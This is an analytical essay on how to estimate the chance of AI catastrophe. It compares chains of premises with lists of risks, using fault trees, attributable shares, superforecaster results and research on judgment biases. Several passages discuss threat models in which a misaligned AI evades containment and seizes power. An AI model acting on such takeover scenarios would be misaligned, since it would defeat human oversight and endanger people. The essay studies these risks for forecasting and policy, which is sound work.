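Another method is to estimate each route on the assumption that the earlier ones did not occur, as Cappelen and colleagues do with their survival stories. In the example, the estimate could start with 4 percent for races. Organizational failure then has about a 1 percent chance in the futures without a catastrophe that involves a race, and rogue AI has about a 2.1 percent chance in the futures without either. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.979, or 93 percent, which leaves the correct 7 percent chance of catastrophe. The routes can be taken in any order, but people find it hard to imagine a world where some dangers have not led to disaster and to adjust their other estimates to fit, as the forecasts about Trump showed.

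The last method is to separate direct causes from conditions that make several of them worse, as Grey and Segerie do with their risk amplifiers. They expect most real cases to have a combination of causes. Misuse could even cause misalignment, for instance if somebody corrupts a system's training.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of an intense race, and the chance of a catastrophe from rogue AI is 6 percent with the race and 1 percent without it. The overall chance is then 0.80 × 6 + 0.20 × 1, or 5 percent. This calculation counts the story of the two companies once, under rogue AI, and still shows how much the race matters. If the race causes the difference, preventing it would reduce the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent.

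This is probably the best method when a list contains both culprits and circumstances. It also takes the most work to estimate, because Grey and Segerie's five amplifiers can be present or absent in 32 combinations, each of which could have a different risk. A race still needs its own entry for the cases where it is the main cause.

### Fault trees and common causes

Fault trees are a standard engineering tool for analyzing disasters with several causes. The disaster goes at the top, and the events that could combine to produce it go below. An "and" gate means that all the events under it have to happen, and an "or" gate means that any one is enough. A fault tree can therefore contain both forms of argument, with a chain of premises at each "and" gate and a list of risks at each "or" gate.

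Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligent system that seizes control and causes a global catastrophe. Near the top are six conditions that all have to hold:

- superintelligence is possible through an AI system that repeatedly improves itself
- people build the system that starts this process
- attempts to contain it fail
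- attempts to give it safe goals fail
- it doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

They gave none of the six a probability, since they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research.

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the disaster, but would not be enough if any one of them didn't happen. For the two companies, a simple cut set is a system with dangerous goals and a failure to check it. A different route to disaster might combine weak security with a group that wants to steal the system to do harm. Listing cut sets gives the story of the companies one entry instead of three. Both cut sets could still occur in the same future, so the sum of their probabilities remains an upper bound on the probability that at least one occurs.

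The race makes a company more likely to skip its checks and to neglect its security, so engineers would call it a common cause. It isn't in either cut set, because a company could do either of these things for other reasons. Common causes are especially dangerous when people rely on several safeguards. Suppose a company's own checks miss a dangerous system 10 percent of the time, and so does an outside audit. If the failures are independent, both miss it 1 percent of the time. But if in 5 percent of cases a race leads the company to skip its checks and rush the auditors so much that they miss the system too, both fail at least 5 percent of the time.

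The same race therefore makes the total risk for a list smaller than the sum of the risks in each category, because the categories overlap. It also makes all the safeguards more likely to fail together than the product of their individual chances of failure would suggest, just as dependence between premises does in a chain.

Failures can also occur together because one leads to the next, which Sienicki and Sienicki call propagation. If both companies use the same flawed safety test, they have a common cause of failure, and using a different test at each company would help. If thieves steal a system from one company and use it to attack the other, the failure propagates, and different tests may not help.

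Fault trees work best when people know in advance how something can fail. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study that used them to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster. Jackson and colleagues point out that a reactor has well-understood parts, while a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has specified. A fault tree counts each known combination of failures correctly but leaves out the unknown ones.

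A risk estimate can be unwelcome even when the machine is well understood. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave a mission such a low chance of success that the agency avoided further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. It relied instead on qualitative methods, including systematic reviews of how parts could fail. Qualitative reviews can't double-count probability because they don't estimate it, but they also let NASA avoid an estimate it didn't want.

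### Shares that add up to more than 100 percent

Epidemiologists often publish figures that would be absurd if anyone added them. The attributable share of a risk factor is the proportion of cases that would not have happened without it, or with less of it. *Global Burden of Disease 2017*, a large international study, gave these shares of deaths from esophageal cancer, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* reports:

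| Risk factor | Attributable share |
|---|---|
| Smoking | 39.1% |
| Alcohol | 31.8% |
| A diet low in fruit | 19.0% |
| High body mass index | 18.6% |
| Chewing tobacco | 7.3% |
| Sum | 115.8% |

For ischemic heart disease, the sum is almost 270 percent, according to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*.

The shares can add up to more than 100 percent without any of them being wrong. If a man would have avoided cancer by giving up either cigarettes or alcohol, his death counts in the shares for both. Likewise, in the case of the two companies, ending the race, doing the checks or building a system with better goals might each have prevented the catastrophe. If every category in the invented example is a necessary cause wherever it plays a part, races account for 57 percent of the 7 percent risk, organizational failure for 43 percent and rogue AI for 71 percent. These add up to 171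 percent, but each is the correct share of the risk that removing that one cause would eliminate.

The esophageal cancer paper also divides the deaths so that each one counts once. It attributes 41.9 percent to single factors and 32.7 percent to combinations of factors, which leaves 25.4 percent for everything else. Smoking's share falls from 39.1 percent to 16.3 percent because deaths involving both smoking and another factor now count under combinations.

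This division relies on strong assumptions. We get the 25.4 percent by multiplying the shares of deaths that each factor doesn't explain, as if the factors were independent. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* uses the same kind of formula but warns that assuming independence is probably an oversimplification. For example, encouraging people to wash their hands is unlikely to work if they have little water.

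The shares attributed to different causes can add up to too much even when no case has two causes. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20 percent of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, and a different 30 percent have one that triples it. The usual formula gives the two exposures shares of 16.7 and 37.5 percent, which add up to about 54 percent, but together they account for only 44 percent. The formula calculates each share as if the other exposure caused no extra cancer, so it divides by too few cases. An expert on misuse could make the same mistake by estimating misuse's share of all AI risk while forgetting to include rogue AI in the total.

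### When separate entries miss the catastrophe

We can also fail to count the story of the two companies at all. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance that their own subject causes a catastrophe by itself. The expert on races thinks that careful companies can compete safely. The expert on organizations thinks that skipping the checks is harmless if the system has good goals, and the expert on rogue AI expects the checks to catch a system with bad ones. All three may be right, but none of their estimates includes the catastrophe that the three problems cause together.

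In the invented example, the chance of a catastrophe caused by races alone is 1 percent, by organizational failure alone 0.5 percent, and by rogue AI alone 2 percent. These add up to 3.5 percent, half the correct total. The chances that each cause "plays a part" added up to 12 percent. A sum of separate estimates is therefore an upper bound only if each estimate includes all the catastrophes that its category helps to cause.

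This error could be large if the worst outcomes come from many small harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" risks, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, hackers break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust anyone riot, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilization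 on its own. Kasirzadeh worries that people who use separate frameworks for social harms and existential risks can miss such problems as they build up.

The story shows why a list could miss something, but it gives little idea of how likely the collapse is. An attack on three continents is a huge event, and most lists would already include it under misuse. The important question is whether the world would have recovered if the other problems hadn't weakened it first. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses weren't permanent, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 spread. This supports the claim that a crisis can become global, but the world recovered from Covid-19, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

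AI also might not keep advancing while society fell apart. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) includes Kasirzadeh's paper among accounts that assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and calls their forecasts rather unlikely. This is a fair objection to accounts that need ever more powerful systems, but it matters less for Kasirzadeh's story, in which the damage comes mainly from AI that is already in use everywhere.

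Adding "accumulative risk" to a list would not solve the problem, because the new entry would overlap with most of the others. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a slow build-up and a sudden disaster are different ways to look at risk and can describe the same catastrophe.

### Can a survival story stop a slow collapse?

Accumulative risk is also a problem for the method of counting ways to survive. Vredenburgh (2025) argues in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that a technical plateau might not save humanity even if it prevented superintelligence, because the danger could come from widespread use of fairly weak systems.

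Vredenburgh compares it to a financial crisis. Over decades, banks held less and less cash. This seemed safe because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules. By the time a shock revealed the weakness, the whole system was fragile. Similarly, an AI accident may come too late to persuade governments to ban dangerous AI. She suggests testing how well social systems would withstand shocks, as central banks do with banks.

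In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that their model can include such cases because it covers such a long period. If weak systems drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, they would have been powerful enough to do it, so by definition there would have been no technical plateau. They add that the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks doesn't separate different outcomes, since AI systems could gain power slowly and then kill everyone at once.

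The definition keeps the formula correct, but Dung's point about labels applies too. Someone choosing a probability for "technical plateau" will probably ask only whether AI will stop getting smarter, and so underestimate the risk.

Vredenburgh sees a further problem for the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose each of 1,000 decisions to deploy AI adds an independent 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator who rejects only decisions that add more than 0.1 percent would approve all of them, and the total risk would be about 9.5 percent.

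Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political difficulty, but they think an ideal use of the principle would avoid it. Each year of development makes further development more likely, so the regulator should count that effect too. At some point the accumulated risk will be too high. This works only if the regulator keeps a running total. In the example, the total passes 0.1 percent at the eleventh decision, although that decision is no riskier than the ten before it.

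## How estimates change with the form of the question

In 2022 a group of skilled forecasters estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises and also gave an overall probability, so the two can be compared. Psychologists have run more careful experiments on simpler chains and lists, often using questions to which they knew the right answers.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

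The forecasting company Good Judgment works with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, paid the company $231,000 to have superforecasters review his report and make their own predictions about its premises.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered alone. Good Judgment labeled ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts. It then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters joined in. After a final round in May 2023, it took the median, or middle value, of everyone's latest forecasts.

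| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, working alone, 2022 | Median, after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
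| **Product of the six figures** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Overall forecast** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By 2023 the group's probabilities for the first three premises multiplied to 42 percent, compared with 21 percent for Carlsmith's. But its probabilities for the last three multiplied to 0.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for his, so almost all of their disagreement is about what happens once dangerous systems are in use.

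The last premise is an odd one to ask forecasters about, since Carlsmith considers it largely a matter of ethics. In 2022 the answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent, with a median of 20 percent among the AI experts and 96.5 percent among the non-experts. Some people who gave low answers may have forgotten to assume that humanity had already lost power. If the group had accepted Carlsmith's 95 percent for this premise, the product of its estimates in 2023 would have been 0.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

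### Why the fivefold gap proves little

The group's overall forecast in 2023 was 1 percent, about five times the product of its medians. A group's medians don't multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do, so this gap doesn't by itself show that the chain made the estimate too low.

Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. Ann says 10 and 90 percent, Ben says 90 and 10, and Cat says 50 and 50. The median for each premise is 50 percent, so the product of the medians is 25 percent. But each person's own product is 9, 9 and 25 percent respectively, so the median of the products is 9 percent. If Cat instead says 10 and 10, the product of the medians falls to 1 percent, while the median of the products is still 9. The product of the medians can therefore be higher or lower than the median of the products, even when nobody has made a mistake.

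In the real exercise, the product of the medians was about three times higher than the median overall forecast in 2022 and five times lower in 2023. The 2023 gap doesn't prove that chains push estimates down, because the 2022 gap would be equally good proof that they push them up.

The superforecasters also answered a separate question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. They gave a 6 percent chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it will lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. This question allows another 130 years for things to go wrong and assumes that AGI arrives, which they thought only 40 percent likely by 2070, so their answer doesn't clearly add to the evidence that people give higher numbers when they aren't asked to multiply. Multiplying 40 percent by 6 percent gives a 2.4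 percent chance that AGI exists by 2070 and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200.

That is still more than 1 percent. Some of the difference must come from the later deadline, and some may come from leaving out the six steps, but the two questions differ in too many ways to say how much comes from each.

The wording could also be read in different ways. An earlier group of reviewers had filled in a very similar questionnaire, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked for rough probabilities of claims it described as imprecise. One reviewer, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, wasn't sure which futures count as a permanent loss of human power, for example whether a world run by digital copies of human minds would. Carlsmith replied that this could depend on whether such copies are human and on how intentional the change was. A forecaster could easily use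 one definition when judging that premise and another when judging the total.

### Did multiplying lower anyone's estimate?

In a survey question about the multiple-stage fallacy, Good Judgment asked respondents whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction.

Seventeen of the 21 superforecasters made their reviews public. The public spreadsheet of their forecasts has no column for this question, but it includes everyone's six probabilities and overall forecast, so readers can work out part of the answer by multiplying the probabilities.

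For 13 of the 21, the overall forecast matches the product, allowing for rounding. Another four can't be compared: one left a premise blank, one wrote only "less than 1%", one wrote "20% or around 0%", and one entry is an average of two sets of forecasts. For the remaining four, the overall forecast clearly differs from the product.

| Superforecaster | Product of own six figures | Overall forecast |
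|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave an overall figure above their product, as critics of chains would expect. The sample is very small, though, and AI expert 4's 700-fold gap seems too large to come from a subtle bias. It's more likely that this person understood the overall question differently from the premises.

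The 13 matches don't support the defenders of chains much either. Most of these people probably multiplied their six numbers and wrote down the result. If so, their overall forecasts are no evidence of what they would have said if asked directly.

The earlier reviewers show the same pattern. Nearly all those who gave a probability for every premise also gave an overall estimate close to the product of those probabilities. The exception is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44 percent but whose overall estimate was 65 percent. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, so he may have adjusted for it on purpose.

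The survey's question would be an imperfect test even if everyone had answered it, because people came to it after working through the whole chain and had to imagine what they would have thought without it. A better test would ask a randomly chosen half of the forecasters for one number and the other half for six.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers a rough comparison. It asked 88 superforecasters directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with no chain of premises to multiply, and their median answer was 0.38 percent. The question was also narrower, since it counted only futures with fewer than 5,000 people left alive and excluded those in which humanity survives but loses power. Still, the result suggests that superforecasters give low estimates of AI risk even when they aren't asked to multiply probabilities.

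### People overestimate "and" and underestimate "or"

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between bets on colored marbles in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973). They could win one bet by drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, and another by drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, even though that bet had a slightly lower chance of winning, at 48 percent (0.9 to the seventh power).

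To win the third bet, people had to get at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent. This was the best of the three bets, but most people preferred the simple 50 percent bet.

The usual explanation is that people start from the number they are given and don't adjust it enough. Ninety percent sounds high, so people think they are likely to succeed on all seven draws, while 10 percent sounds low even when one success in seven draws is enough. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who discussed these results in 1974, thought the same habit makes people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when every step has to work. They also thought it makes people underestimate the chance that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail when the failure of any one of its many parts is enough.

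If people overestimate sequences when they judge them as a whole, then multiplying the probabilities in a premise chain should give a lower, more accurate estimate. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's complaint. If someone's gut estimate for Carlsmith's scenario is 20 percent but their premises multiply to 5 percent, the gut estimate may be too high.

Readers of a risk list that contains several small dangers may underestimate the chance that at least one of them happens. If a list has seven independent dangers, each with a 10 percent chance, a reader might put the combined chance at around 20 percent, when it is about 52 percent.

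Unlike people estimating AI risk, Bar-Hillel's subjects knew that 90 percent of the marbles were red and that one draw had no effect on the next. Yudkowsky complains that people get the probabilities of the steps wrong. He and Bar-Hillel could both be right, because someone can overestimate the probability of a whole sequence when guessing it directly and underestimate the probabilities of its steps when splitting it up. Which method is better then depends on which error is larger, and the marble experiment measures only the first.

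### A detailed story sounds more likely

Tversky and Kahneman found a stronger version of the effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second description, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

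Professional forecasters made a similar error about world events. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to believe.

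Adding steps to a chain can make it seem more likely to anyone who reads it as a story. "AI takes power" may sound far-fetched, while "competition rewards companies for releasing AI they don't fully understand, it causes a trillion dollars of damage, and then it takes power" sounds like something that could happen. But the longer version is less probable, because more things have to happen. Readers who multiply the probabilities of the steps will at least notice that each added step lowers the result.

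Lists can also distort estimates, because they often illustrate each category with a story. Critch and Tsimerman's story of robots, solar panels and starvation describes one very specific way for humanity to die by accident. A reader who finds accidental extinction more likely after reading the story than after reading the bare category is making much the same mistake as the forecasters.

### What a list leaves out

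Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied incomplete lists in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many failures out of 100 each branch would account for. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems", and people who saw it assigned that last branch 7.8 percent of failures.

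Other people saw a diagram with three of the named branches removed. The problems on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47 percent, judging by the answers of people who saw the full diagram. It rose to only 14 percent. With a different three branches removed, it should have been 61 percent and was 23 percent. People assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimates for "all other problems" were still far too low.

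For AI, this suggests that readers will give too little weight to dangers missing from a list, even if the list has a line for "anything else". It also supports Dung's worry about ways to survive that nobody has listed.

People in the car experiment were dividing a fixed total of 100 failures among the causes, so the results show which causes they neglect when they know that something has gone wrong. They don't show that a shorter list makes people think cars start more reliably.

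### What a list adds

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler measured how splitting a category changes the total estimate for it. They asked students to estimate the likelihood of different causes of death for a randomly chosen person who had died in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave it 58 percent on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates of 22, 18 and 33 percent add up to 73 percent. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32 percent as a single category to 53 percent when they were split into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

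The estimates for the six parts add up to 126 percent, but they should add up to 100 because every death belongs to exactly one part. The total is too high because naming a possibility brings it to mind, and people then find more reasons to believe in it.

Tversky and Koehler's theory describes each possibility as having a certain amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

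P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support. Splitting A into parts usually increases its support, because each part reminds people of evidence they had overlooked. If A and B each have a support of 10, A gets 50 percent. If naming the parts of A raises its support to 15, A gets 60 percent, though nobody has learned anything new about the world.

Doctors make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave physicians a description of a patient and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living between one and ten years, or living more than ten years. Only one of these can happen, but the average estimates added up to 164 percent.

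A longer list of AI risks should therefore produce a higher total estimate. If one survey asks about "catastrophe caused by AI" and another asks separately about 24 risks, the second survey's estimates will add up to more, even if the risks don't overlap. The sum of Saeri and colleagues' figures for 24 subdomains may be inflated both by this effect and by overlap between the subdomains.

The effect of listing examples is harder to predict for chains, because the examples can count for or against a premise. Naming five ways for AI to cause a trillion dollars of damage should raise a reader's probability for that premise, while naming five ways to prevent the damage should lower it. Someone who wants a low overall probability can list everything that might go right at each step. That would make the estimate too low even if the reader conditioned each premise on the earlier ones correctly and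 had no bias toward middling probabilities.

Listing examples can also lower an estimate. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". The unusual examples seem to have distracted them from heart disease and cancer. A writer who illustrates AI risk with bizarre scenarios could make readers less worried.

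The marble and cause-of-death experiments both show that a list produces a higher number than a single question about the whole, but the higher number isn't always more accurate. People underestimated the "or" when they judged the marbles as a whole, so adding up the parts properly would have helped. With the deaths, splitting natural causes into a list raised the estimate from 58 to 73 percent, which was closer to the true share of more than 90 percent. Splitting unnatural causes raised the estimate from 32 to 53 percent, which was further from the true share of less than 10 percent. Nobody knows the right answer for AI, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a list makes estimates of AI risk more or less accurate.

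### When splitting a question makes the answer more accurate

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) compared direct estimates with split estimates in *Judgmental Decomposition*, using quantities that people can estimate by multiplying. For example, someone could estimate how many haircuts a country buys in a year by multiplying its population by the number of haircuts each person gets per year.

They expected splitting to help when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. A reanalysis of earlier studies supported this. Splitting improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but was no better than a direct guess on six others. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made other estimates less accurate.

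The risk of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, but people disagree about whether it is extreme, as a probability of 0.001 percent would be, or moderate, like 40 percent. This research therefore supports using a chain of premises if the risk is tiny, but gives much less reason to use one if the risk is large. A person would need to know roughly how large the risk is before knowing whether a chain would help them estimate it.

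These results may also not apply to chains of premises, because the errors may not cancel. Someone estimating the number of haircuts may guess too high on the population and too low on haircuts per person, so the two errors partly cancel. But a preference for middling numbers can push the estimates for every premise in the same direction.

### Why the average and the middle estimate differ

The superforecasters' answers from 2022 look quite different depending on whether one uses the median or the mean. Among the 18 people who gave a usable overall number, the median is 0.3 percent but the mean is 2.6 percent, because five gave 5 percent or more and most of the others gave numbers close to zero.

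Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) argues that premise chains inherently produce this kind of lopsided spread. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer with a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people about premises similar to Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline and assuming that AGI arrives. He then combined their answers to different premises into many artificial forecasts and examined the spread of the products.

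A chain of two premises is enough to show what happens. Suppose the right probability for each premise is either 10 or 90 percent, and someone has no idea which. Suppose also that learning about one premise would tell them nothing about the other. There are four equally likely cases:

| | Second premise is 10% | Second premise is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **First premise is 10%** | 1% | 9% |
| **First premise is 90%** | 9% | 81% |

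The median risk is 9 percent, and the risk is below 10 percent in three of the four cases. But the mean is (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) ÷ 4, or 25 percent. A product of probabilities is high only if every one of them is high, so most cases end up with a low risk and a few with a very high one.

The gap between the mean and the median grows with the number of premises. With six premises like these, the mean is 1.6 percent and the median is 0.07 percent, more than 20 times lower.

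Froolow's survey produced a distribution of the same shape. About a third of the artificial forecasts put the risk below 1 percent, more than half put it below 3 percent, and 7.6 percent put it above 35 percent. He gave 1.6 percent as the best single estimate, which he calculated by converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability. (The same method gives 12.5 percent in the two-premise example.) The ordinary mean of his forecasts was 9.65 percent, about six times his 1.6 percent estimate.

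For a person deciding what to do, the probability of catastrophe has to be the mean. If there were 100 worlds for each of the four cases in the table, catastrophe would happen in 1, 9, 9 and 81 of them, which makes 100 out of 400, or 25 percent. The overall probability is 25 percent even though the risk is below 10 percent in three of the four cases.

One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* made the point with a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The mean is 25 percent, so the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about a 9 percent chance, and someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

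Froolow's method is easier to defend as a way of combining different people's opinions, and another commenter noted that his data came from a survey of this kind. Froolow also cared more about the spread than the single estimate, and thought that neither kind of mean was a good substitute for it. But a person whose 10 percent estimate of the risk already accounts for their uncertainty has no reason to lower it to 1.6 percent because that uncertainty is lopsided.

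The spread also has no single correct shape. A 10 percent chance of disaster could be an even chance of facing a 9.9 or a 10.1 percent risk, or a 10 percent chance of facing a 99.1 percent risk and a 90 percent chance of facing a 0.1 percent risk. The overall risk is the same, but the median is 10 percent in the first description and 0.1 percent in the second. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world can therefore be true or false, depending on which unknowns someone treats as facts about the world and which they treat as chance.

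The spread also depends on whether the premises are linked. Someone who thinks safe AI is hard to build may also think that dangerous AI is hard to stop, and combining one person's answer on the first premise with another person's answer on the second loses this link. If the two premises in the example are always both 10 percent or both 90 percent, the possible risks are 1 and 81 percent, and the mean rises from 25 to 41 percent.

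## Which form helps more in choosing what to work on

Someone who wants to make an AI catastrophe less likely needs a different number from P(doom). They need to know how much a particular effort would lower the total probability of catastrophe, which is its marginal risk reduction:

marginal risk reduction = P(catastrophe without the effort) − P(catastrophe with it)

They can then compare efforts by dividing each reduction by its cost.

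The biggest danger isn't always the best one to work on. Suppose a shopkeeper has a 10 percent chance of a burglary this year and a 2 percent chance of a flood, and both would do the same damage. Steel shutters costing $5,000 would cut the chance of a burglary to 7 percent, while a $50 door seal would cut the chance of a flood to 0.5 percent. The shutters remove twice as much risk but cost a hundred times as much, so she should buy the seal first.

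Neither a chain of premises nor a list of risks shows how much of the risk from AI a million dollars could remove. Someone who knew the exact size of that risk would still have to work this out.

### Halving a premise

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises doesn't show which premise to work on, because halving any of them cuts his overall estimate from 5.1 percent to 2.6 percent. This holds even for premises that are hard to change. Perhaps only a worldwide ban could change whether APS systems become feasible, and hardly anyone could change whether humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe.

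Taking ten percentage points off each premise, instead of halving it, does rank the premises. The reduction lowers the total by 1.3 points for either of the 40 percent premises and by 0.5 for the 95 percent premise. But this ranking is useful only if a ten-point reduction takes about the same effort for every premise, and there is no reason to expect that.

One effort may also lower the probabilities of several premises. A reliable test for dangerous goals, for example, could make safe systems easier to build, discourage companies from deploying dangerous ones, and help people stop a system that has started to seek power. If the test lowered the probabilities of those three premises from 40, 65 and 40 percent to 30, 50 and 35 percent, the total would fall to 2.6 percent, about the same as if one premise's probability were halved.

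The side effects can also be bad. A technique that makes AI easier to control may also make AI more useful, and so attract more investment. If the technique lowers the probability of the difficulty premise from 40 to 30 percent but raises feasibility from 65 to 75 percent and incentives from 80 to 90 percent, the overall probability is 5.0 percent, almost the same as before.

A chain also exaggerates the value of working on a premise that the catastrophe doesn't need. The tree built from Carlsmith's premises, which uses some invented numbers, puts the total chance of catastrophe at 6.9 percent. Halving the chance of strong incentives lowers that total only to 5.5 percent, because catastrophes can still happen where incentives are weak. Halving the chance that the systems are feasible lowers it to 3.4 percent.

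### Halving a category

Suppose a list of AI risks includes misuse, with an estimated 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Halving that chance lowers the total chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point, and by less if another risk would have caused a catastrophe in some of the same futures anyway.

Working on a condition that several categories share may reduce risk more than working on any single category. Suppose three categories each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and never overlap, and a race between companies accounts for 0.6 percentage points of each. Ending the race would remove 1.8 points of risk, nearly as much as eliminating one category. A funder who only compares the categories with each other could miss this.

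A list without numbers makes it easy to treat unequal dangers equally. Suppose a foundation has four grants to give, and each grant cuts the remaining risk in one category by a tenth. The categories have risks of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent, but the foundation doesn't know this and gives one grant to each. This removes 0.56 percentage points of risk, while giving all four grants to the largest category would have removed about 1.4. An equal split also depends on how the writer happened to divide the list. If misuse is one of four entries, it gets a quarter of the money, but splitting it into bioweapons, cyberattacks and propaganda raises its share to half.

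(An equal split isn't always foolish. It makes more sense when nobody has any idea which dangers are larger, or when the first grant in each area does far more good than the next.)

Forecasts can supply some of the missing weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters answered separate questions about several harms, including losses from cybercrime and large economies sliding into authoritarianism. For many of the questions, they were told to assume a particular pace of AI progress. Comparing the answers for fast and slow progress gives a rough idea of how much risk faster progress adds, which is closer to what a funder needs than a single probability. But this is the effect of a change across the whole field, which few funders can bring about.

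The two forms also make different opportunities easy to miss. Carlsmith's chain leaves out people who want to make a pathogen, so it wouldn't lead a reader to think of asking DNA suppliers to screen their orders. A list includes "malicious use", but the label doesn't show whether it would be easiest to stop an attacker from learning how to make the pathogen, getting the materials, producing it or releasing it.

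### The many-risks argument against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a list to argue for a policy. It opposes the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build AGI before its rivals because the winner could dominate everyone else. Supporters of racing often admit that misaligned AI would be dangerous, but hope that technical research will solve that problem during the race.

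Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that misaligned AGI taking over is only one of five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something about as bad. In the other four, somebody uses obedient AGI to dominate the world, a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions leads to collapse, or people gradually hand power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first danger. They argue that racing makes all five worse because it sacrifices caution for speed and leaves too little time to develop treaties, laws and institutions.

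They call the five risks independent, which seems mainly to mean that they rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. The chance that at least one happens also depends on whether they are statistically independent. With a 5 percent chance for each risk, it is 22.6 percent if they are statistically independent, but only 5 percent if they always happen together.

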